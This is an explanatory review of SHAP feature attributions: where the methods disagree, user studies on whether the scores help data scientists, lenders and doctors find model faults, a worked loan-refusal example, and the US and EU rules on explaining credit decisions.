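To see how people handle such disagreements, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was an option, and one of the slope methods only 7 per cent. Some trusted a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that correctly shows a strange pattern in the model will look wrong. Fourteen participants said they met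 disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the bank's model, the slope is 0.5 for debts and −2 for time in the job, so a method that reports slopes ranks the job first and gives it a negative sign. SHAP gives the applicant 10 for debts and 6 for the job, so it ranks debts first and gives both a positive sign. Both explanations are exactly right. Another year in the job would lower her risk by 2 points, and her short time there puts her risk 6 points above that of someone with average time in the job. By the measures of Krishna and colleagues, the two explanations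 disagree on both ranks and on one of the two signs.

The experiments fit this explanation. On the data about defendants and loan applicants, the plain slope agreed strongly with SmoothGrad's averaged slope, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the slope by the feature's value. Agreement between these two pairs was poor, as expected if the first pair measures the effect of a small change and the second measures a contribution compared with a baseline. An analyst who knows which of these measurements the reader needs can choose a method before seeing any scores.

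That explains only part of the disagreement. Methods disagreed about as much on a neural network as on a simple logistic regression, or more, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder for every method to approximate, so that each makes different errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between their explanations as well as for accuracy. This would spare analysts some confusion, but methods can also agree on a misleading answer, as interventional SHAP and the slope do about the weight of the empty crate in the warehouse example.

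## Do the scores help people find a model's faults?

Many people use SHAP scores to check for faults. A data scientist wants to know whether a model has learned something absurd before her company uses it, and a doctor wants to know whether the prediction for her patient is wrong. Even correct scores might not help with either task, so researchers have tested whether they help people find faults.

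These experiments measure people's confidence in the model, how often they agree with it, and how often they are right. An explanation can raise one of these and not the others. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases on her own, and the model is right in 80. If she follows the model every time because of its explanations, she will be right more often, but she will no longer catch any of its mistakes.

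### Planted faults in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists what usually goes wrong in their work, then built those problems into a task about predicting income from US census data. Eleven other data scientists at a large technology company each got the data, a trained model and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP on a boosted-tree model, and the other six used a generalized additive model, whose curves they could read directly. Each participant answered questions that pointed to the places where something was wrong.

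| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994, so the model might not work today | 10 |
| Twenty single explanations are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 |
| Missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 |
| Weekly working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
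| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

People can notice the first problem without looking at any scores. The participants made only 11 of a possible 44 discoveries of the four faults in the data columns. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38, didn't know why it was there, and decided it made sense.

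Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but didn't significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a chart for a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood it completely. Many thought it showed the prediction itself.

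People who used SHAP read their charts less accurately than those who used the additive model, and found the task harder. But the two groups had different models and different charts, so the scores may not be the cause. The study also had no group without explanations, so it shows that the tools didn't prevent overconfidence, but not that they caused it.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts better and were less willing to put the model into use. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found a similar difference. The novices used such tools out of curiosity, while the experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious.

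### Judging a single prediction

Banks and hospitals often use models to raise alerts, which a person then has to confirm or dismiss. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people decide. They showed 102 undergraduates ten cases, each a person whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000. The students saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence, and judged whether the model was right. They then saw the same cases again with SHAP scores.

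The students' accuracy was 59 per cent without the scores and 61 per cent with them. A further test showed that any difference was probably smaller than 5 percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. However, the students had answered once before seeing the scores, and may have been reluctant to change their minds.

A second experiment avoided this problem. In it, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw SHAP scores for one set of pupils and no scores for another. Again, accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the scores, but this result is much less precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

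The SHAP scores did change what people thought about. When a pupil's absences had a large score, 11 of 29 participants who saw the scores mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no scores. But there was no sign that this made their judgments better.

Weerts and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that explanations based on Shapley values made people significantly better at predicting a model's output. The two findings are compatible, because someone can predict a model's output for a patient without knowing whether that output is correct.

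### Faults that the user does not suspect

A spurious signal is a clue that appears with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on such signals and tested whether explanations revealed the signals. In one experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a model that recognizes dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a spurious signal.

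| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the faulty models. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since people with any of the explanations moved from recommending the faulty model to being neutral about it. But a neutral rating may not stop anyone from using the model, and only people who had both a warning and the concept scores turned against it.

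None of the participants saw SHAP scores. The closest method to SHAP in the study was integrated gradients, which the researchers tested without participants. On X-rays of hands, they compared its heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the hospital tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.67 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.46 for one that did not. So a heat map could wrongly suggest that a model relied on the tag, much as the watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs received importance in networks that had not learned to use them. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods revealed it reliably.

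An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at X-rays without one, and those heat maps don't show that a tag would change the prediction. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. It proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a fault, a person still has to notice it.

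### Later experiments with lenders and doctors

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan applications, with a bonus for correct decisions. One group had no help. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83 per cent. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: a bar chart of SHAP scores, similar applicants, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals, which show changes that would have reversed the prediction.

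Cau and Spano expected the SHAP group to be the most accurate, but it wasn't. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. Counterfactuals made people rely more on the model when it was right, so the improvement is not evidence that they helped anyone catch its mistakes.

The task was harder than real lending in one respect, because the researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes. The model was right in only five of the eight cases. It was right in two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones. People were more likely to follow the model when its confidence was high, even though its high-confidence predictions were right less often in these eight cases.

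Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. High confidence scores greatly increased their trust but made their diagnoses less accurate, because they relied on the system too much. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with it. A confidence score is not an attribution, but SHAP charts often appear beside one. The students in the experiments by Weerts and colleagues also relied more on the model's confidence than on the SHAP scores.

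SHAP can make doctors more willing to follow a system's advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw a system's recommendation and then decided again. Some recommendations came alone, some with SHAP scores, and some with SHAP scores and a written clinical interpretation.

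The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the recommendation. For example, a doctor who first plans two units of blood, gets a recommendation of six and settles on four has moved halfway. Senior doctors moved 34 per cent of the way on average with the recommendation alone, 57 per cent with SHAP scores and 73 per cent with the interpretation as well. The differences were small and not significant in surgical departments. Average ratings of the system's usability rose from 60 to 69 and then 73 out of 100. The explanations improved acceptance and satisfaction, but the study did not measure whether the doctors' decisions became more accurate.

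Explanations don't always increase agreement. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, had 32 physicians estimate the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing a system's estimate. The physicians' estimates typically moved 4 percentage points closer to the system's, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) described a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images. Adding explanations to recommendations sometimes did more harm than good, possibly because people are persuaded just by being given an explanation. This study shouldn't be counted as a result about SHAP, since explanations of images can take many other forms.

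Doctors also judge explanations by what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, participants strongly supported SHAP, and many said its scores matched their clinical experience. One doctor was pleased that the top feature on the chart was the blood marker she would have guessed. Such agreement is some evidence that a model has learned sound medicine. But a model can weigh the usual features sensibly and still be wrong about an unusual patient. In that case, a familiar-looking chart would reassure a doctor who should be suspicious.

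### Faults that explanations have exposed

Explanations have sometimes helped people find a model's faults. In the best-known demonstration, which used LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing which parts of the pictures the classifier relied on, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

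Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP itself to look for faults in their model of hospital procedure times. They simulated several years of the model's use and computed SHAP scores for its error instead of its prediction. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap hardly showed in the overall error, but it did show in the scores for one of the rooms. Scores for another feature, general anaesthesia, led them to a real, temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed before.

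The ages in the census experiment are an example of a data leak, in which the training data contain a clue to the answer that will not be available later. Only high earners had their missing ages replaced with 38, so being 38 became evidence of a high income. The charts showed a spike at 38, and four of the 11 data scientists questioned it.

In each of these cases, the fault affected a single feature that people could recognize, and it left a pattern that looked wrong. People don't need special training to doubt that snow makes an animal a wolf, or that income jumps at 38 and falls again at 39. The hospital's fault stood out because the researchers could compare the scores with those from earlier months. People could then confirm each suspicion by checking the pictures or records, without relying on the scores.

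Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed the duplicated information about education, which left no such pattern. When two columns hold the same information, the method can split the credit between them, making each look less important. A fault that depends on a combination of features would be even harder to see in a list that scores each feature separately.

### The scores or the way people see them?

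Some of the trouble comes from the charts. Several of the cardiovascular professionals didn't understand the SHAP axis until someone briefly explained it. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians don't understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated several new ways of presenting SHAP scores above the standard bar charts and heat maps. They gave the highest ratings to charts that grouped the scores by symptom and came with a written summary.

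*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of their presentation. Members of the public and medical students compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1. They felt they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. But most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for format, which suggests that people mainly preferred text to charts.

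These studies measured what people liked, trusted or felt they understood, so they don't show that a better display helps people find a model's faults. Two other results suggest that a better display may not be enough. In the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues, the scores didn't make students noticeably more accurate, even though the students were taking a machine learning course and had only five features to consider. In the loan experiment, people found counterfactuals harder to understand but made better decisions with them, so ease of understanding can't be all that matters.

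A fair test would show the same scores in several formats, train only some of the participants to read them, and count how many of the model's mistakes each group catches. If the test counted only how often people accept the model's advice, a clearer display could look like an improvement even if it made them miss more mistakes. In the experiment on blood products, the written interpretation led doctors to follow the recommendations more closely, which helps patients only when the recommendations are better than the doctors' own plans.

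## When can a practitioner rely on the scores?

When explanations have helped people find a real fault in a model, they have confirmed the fault by other means. How far a practitioner can rely on a score depends on the question she is asking and on whether someone then checks the finding in another way. The table covers five common uses and assumes that the scores are well estimated and the model's owner is honest.

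| Use | Exact question | Does SHAP answer it? | Value function | What to check | What answers it better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Does the model respond to something it should ignore? | Partly, by suggesting where to look | Interventional | The records behind an odd score | Running the model with the feature changed |
| Choosing features | How much accuracy would be lost without this feature? | No | Interventional on shuffled columns, if at all | Whether another feature holds the same information | Refitting without the feature |
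| Giving reasons for a refusal | Which facts raised the predicted risk, and what would have changed the decision? | Only the first part, and only compared with a stated group | Interventional | Whether changing each reason changes the prediction | Counterfactuals |
| Auditing for discrimination | Does the model treat groups differently, and why? | Not reliably | Interventional for direct use, conditional for proxies | Who chose the records and ran the software | Comparing outcomes by group, also among similar people |
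| Supporting a scientific claim | Does this feature affect the outcome in the world? | No | Conditional, for associations only | Whether other accurate models agree | An experiment |

### Debugging and choosing features

Debugging is the safest use because a false lead wastes little time. If a data scientist checks 40 records because of an odd score and finds nothing wrong, she has lost an hour. Interventional scores fit this purpose, since she wants to know what the model does with its inputs. Even a score that comes from impossible records can help her find where the model behaves badly.

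A chart that looks normal is much weaker evidence, because most of the data scientists in the census experiment missed most of the planted faults. A practitioner still needs tests that don't depend on the scores, such as comparing error rates between subgroups.

Teams that track scores from month to month should keep the same background data. Suppose the bank draws a new background sample each month, and average debts rise from 30 to 34 per cent of income. Each applicant's score for debts then falls by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

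The direct way to test whether a feature can be dropped is to retrain the model without it and compare accuracy on new data. Related features need to be removed together. If the data record time in the job in both years and months, dropping either column doesn't reduce accuracy, but dropping both may reduce it a lot. With 20 features, testing each one takes 20 refits and testing every pair takes another 190, so an analyst with a large model may want a shortlist first. SHAP can provide one, ideally computed on data in which each column has been shuffled separately, because a feature can score zero on every real record and still matter.

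### Auditing and scientific claims

An auditor can begin by comparing the model's decisions by group, and then among people who match on the acceptable features. The auditor can also refit the model without the protected attribute. If the gap between groups stays about the same, other features probably carry the same information.

The practitioner should compute SHAP scores after these tests, on records she has drawn herself. Even then, the score for ethnicity doesn't establish whether a model discriminates. It may be low because the owner altered the model, or high because the model uses ethnicity only to correct another feature.

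A researcher can use the scores to form a scientific hypothesis but not to confirm it. For example, she may accurately report that a hotel model predicts above-average satisfaction mainly for guests who rated the breakfast highly, but she can't conclude that better breakfasts would make guests happier. The association is more credible if several accurate models agree on it, but they could all have learned it from the same data even if it isn't causal.

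### A refusal, from scores to reasons

Suppose the bank replaces its linear model with one that also considers an applicant's credit record:

risk = 5 + 0.5 × (debt as a percentage of income) − 2 × (years in the job) + 20 × (credit problem)

The last term adds 20 points if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year or has a credit history of less than two years. Having both adds no more than having one. As before, applicants average debts of 30 per cent and 6 years in the job, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 30. One in five has missed a payment, one in four has a short history, and all the features are independent.

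The share of applicants with neither problem is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent, so 40 per cent have at least one. The last term therefore adds 20 × 0.4 = 8 points on average, and the average prediction is 5 + 15 − 12 + 8 = 16.

A man applies with debts of 40 per cent, 5 years in the job, a missed payment and a short credit history. His predicted risk is 5 + 20 − 10 + 20 = 35, so the bank refuses him. His score for debts is 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 5, and his score for the job is −2 × (5 − 6) = 2. The missed payment and the short history share the last term. Whichever comes first in the order adds 12 by raising that term from its average of 8 to 20, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 6. The four scores sum to 19, the difference between his predicted risk of 35 and the average of 16.

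If the bank reports the two highest scores, its letter will give a missed payment and a short credit history as the reasons. The bank can check these reasons by changing his record and running the model again.

| Change to his record | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 35 | Refused |
| A longer credit history | 35 | Refused |
| Both of these | 15 | Approved |
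| Debts of 30 per cent instead of 40 | 30 | Approved |
| Eight years in the job instead of five | 29 | Approved |

Both stated reasons fail this test. Suppose his credit history is six months long when he reads the letter, and he waits a year so that the missed payment no longer counts. His history is then 18 months long, still too short. The extra year in the job lowers his risk only to 33, and the bank refuses him again. Paying off a quarter of his debts would have been enough, but debts ranked third and the letter left them out.

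The letter misleads because it lists the two problems as separate reasons, when either one alone would raise his risk as much as both together. Its facts are still correct, since the model did use both problems and his risk would be 15 without them. Scores for pairs would have shown the overlap. Each problem would get 12 and the pair −12, which cancels the contribution of the second problem.

The bank should also check whether the ranking stays the same under other defensible choices. It could compare him with the people it only just approved. Suppose they have an average risk of 29, average debts of 28 per cent and an average of 2 years in the job, and 70 per cent of them have a credit problem. The bank could also record the two problems in one column, or replace each debt figure with the middle of its range, so that his 40 per cent, in the range from 40 to 60, becomes 50. The last row of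 the table assumes that using the middle of each range leaves average debts at 30 per cent.

| Version | Missed payment | Short history | Debts | Job | Prediction minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 35 − 16 = 19 |
| Compared with people only just approved | 3 | 3 | 6 | −6 | 35 − 29 = 6 |
| One column for both credit problems | 12 together | 12 together | 5 | 2 | 35 − 16 = 19 |
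| Debts entered as a range | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 40 − 16 = 24 |

Debts rank first in two of the four versions, and a credit problem ranks first in the other two. With a single column, "credit problem" passes the test, because changing it from yes to no lowers his risk to 15. But he can no longer see from it that he has two problems to resolve. His time in the job counts in his favor in the second version, even though three more years there would have got him the loan.

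His debts are the most dependable single reason, because in every version they have a positive score and reducing them to 30 per cent reverses the decision. A useful letter would tell him this. It would also explain that either the missed payment or the short history is enough to trigger the same 20 points, so resolving only one would not help.

### What the law and supervisors require

None of the laws below mentions SHAP. Two papers for financial supervisors mention it or the Shapley value, but neither is legally binding.

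In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a passing score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Conditional scores are therefore risky, because they can be nonzero for a feature the model never used.

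The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons for a credit denial and gives two example methods for credit-scoring systems. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, interventional SHAP scores give the same rankings if the background data come from the matching group of applicants. The commentary also allows other methods with substantially similar results, so a lender has some basis for using SHAP on an additive model.

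The position is less clear for a model with interactions, because its factors don't have separate points to compare. In the invented refusal, the credit problems rank first if the man is compared with all applicants, but his debts rank first if he is compared with those who only just passed. Neither comparison would show him which change would be enough to pass, but the commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor counted against an applicant.

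European law is closer to requiring the kind of answer he needs. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month (C-203/22). A credit-rating firm had judged her a poor risk using an automated assessment. When she asked why, the firm told her only that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

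The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

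This describes a counterfactual, such as telling the man that he would have been approved with debts of 30 per cent. A list of scores of 6, 6, 5 and 2 does not fit the suggestion well. The judgment neither endorses nor rules out SHAP, so a company could include the scores in an explanation that also meets the Court's requirements.

The judgment does little to help a person check an explanation for herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the woman the formula, the value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this recommendation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, however, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

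The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also gives a right to people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organization that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a European leasing association, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. SHAP scores might help identify the main elements of a decision, but they can't show the system's role, such as whether an employee could overrule it.

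In July, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a later chapter, so it still applies from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III. On this reading, the right has no practical effect on lenders before then.

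Even after that date, the Act will exempt high-risk systems already in use until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that a system keeps the exemption if its design is unchanged. Until the Act covers their lender's system, rejected applicants in the EU will have to rely mainly on the right the Court recognized, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

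Financial supervisors are more interested in whether a bank understands its own models. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives only its authors' views, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) name SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as useful techniques. They cite a British survey in which SHAP was one of the two most widely used methods. They also warn that explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether one is correct. They suggest supervisors may need to require several methods, because a single one may not be informative enough.

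The same paper summarizes 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under that guidance, insurers might be allowed to use complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognize the limits of those tools. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models instead. The guidance thus accepts SHAP conditionally, as one safeguard among several.

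On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate, but does not name SHAP. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

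Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and an examiners' handbook on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the 2021 edition of that handbook for the requirement that banks decide whether a model's explainability is appropriate to its use, so their account of American supervision needs checking against the newer text. The changes do not affect an applicant's right to reasons under Regulation B.

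### What a report of SHAP scores should disclose

A reader can't judge a SHAP score without knowing how the analyst computed it. A report should give at least the following:

- The version of the model and the output that the scores add up to, such as risk points, a probability or log-odds.
- The baseline, whom the background data represent, the number of records, and who chose them and how.
- The value function, with the estimation method if it is conditional. For trees, this includes whether the software used the path-dependent version.
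- The software, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults.
- The encoding of each feature, including any ranges, merged categories or columns whose scores the analyst added up.
- The sampling error, or the spread of the scores over repeated runs with new background records.
- The largest interactions, or the residuals if scores for pairs are too expensive.
- For a ranking of features, the records it covers and whether the analyst dropped the signs before averaging.
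- The result of changing each top feature and running the model again.

Most of this fits into a few lines for the man's refusal. The scores explain his predicted risk of 35, which is above the limit of 30. They are exact interventional scores, with all applicants as the background data and a baseline of 16. The two credit problems overlap, with a pair score of −12. Removing either one alone leaves the risk at 35, but reducing his debts to 30 per cent of income reverses the decision.

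Explanations for customers often leave out nearly all of this information. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from the insurance supervisors, in which an insurer tells a customer that her driving history had a 40 per cent impact on her premium, her vehicle 30 per cent and her location 20 per cent. She can't tell whether each factor raised or lowered her premium, or whose premium hers is being compared with. Percentages also stop making sense when scores have different signs. If the man is compared with people who only just got a loan, his debts would have an impact of 100 per cent, each credit problem 50 per cent, and his job −100 per cent.

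Disclosing the settings behind the scores helps most when someone else can repeat the calculation, which requires access to the model and the data. A model owner with an interest in the result can disclose every setting and still have chosen records that mislead.

### Readable models, limited use or logic

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that no post hoc explanation can match a complex model perfectly, because a perfect one would make the model unnecessary. This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A SHAP score summarizes a single prediction and can be exactly right about what it measures, as the man's scores were. But the bank's formula would have shown him something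 his scores did not, that one credit problem counts against an applicant as much as two.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, because simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on tables of data with meaningful features. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as the proprietary COMPAS system.

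Tests by Tan and colleagues suggest that a readable additive model would lose little accuracy on credit or pneumonia data but a good deal on bicycle rentals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that supervisors disagree about whether explainable models are less accurate. The European Banking Authority sees a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, while a paper from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute notes that complex models aren't always more accurate.

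A bank can find out how much a complex model improves on a readable one by training both on its own data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They would allow models that fall somewhat short of the standard for explainability if their performance is clearly and significantly better and they have safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions.

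People can still draw wrong conclusions from a readable model. The warehouse formula is very simple, but someone might conclude from it that heavier crates hold lighter goods.

Other researchers would still use SHAP, but within stated limits. Chen and colleagues choose the value function to suit the purpose, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a safer procedure for people who will use SHAP to discard features anyway. A practical reason for this position is that many organizations already use models they can't easily replace, including models from outside suppliers, and SHAP gives them an inexpensive first look. However, limits protect only people who know about them, and few of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed could even describe the score axis of a chart accurately.

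Marques-Silva and colleagues would replace SHAP with explanations based on logic. In the invented refusal, if debts can be as low as zero and people can stay in a job for 20 years, each of the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the refusal contains the man's debts, his time in the job and one of his two credit problems, the missed payment or the short history. Scores based on whether a set of facts guarantees the refusal are then 5/12 each for debts and time in the job, and 1/12 each for the two credit problems.

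This reverses the SHAP ranking and agrees with the test of changing one fact at a time, in which only changing his debts or his job could turn the refusal into an approval. The logic-based scores are better for this purpose, but they rate debts and the job equally and don't show how much either would have to change, so he would still need a counterfactual. They also become hard to compute for large models.

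Logic-based scores also depend on which values the analyst allows each feature to take, and the analyst has to disclose that choice. If the analyst allowed no more than 7 years in the job, changing the man's time in the job alone could lower his risk only to 31, which is still a refusal. His time in the job would then be irrelevant and score zero, although neither the model nor his application had changed.
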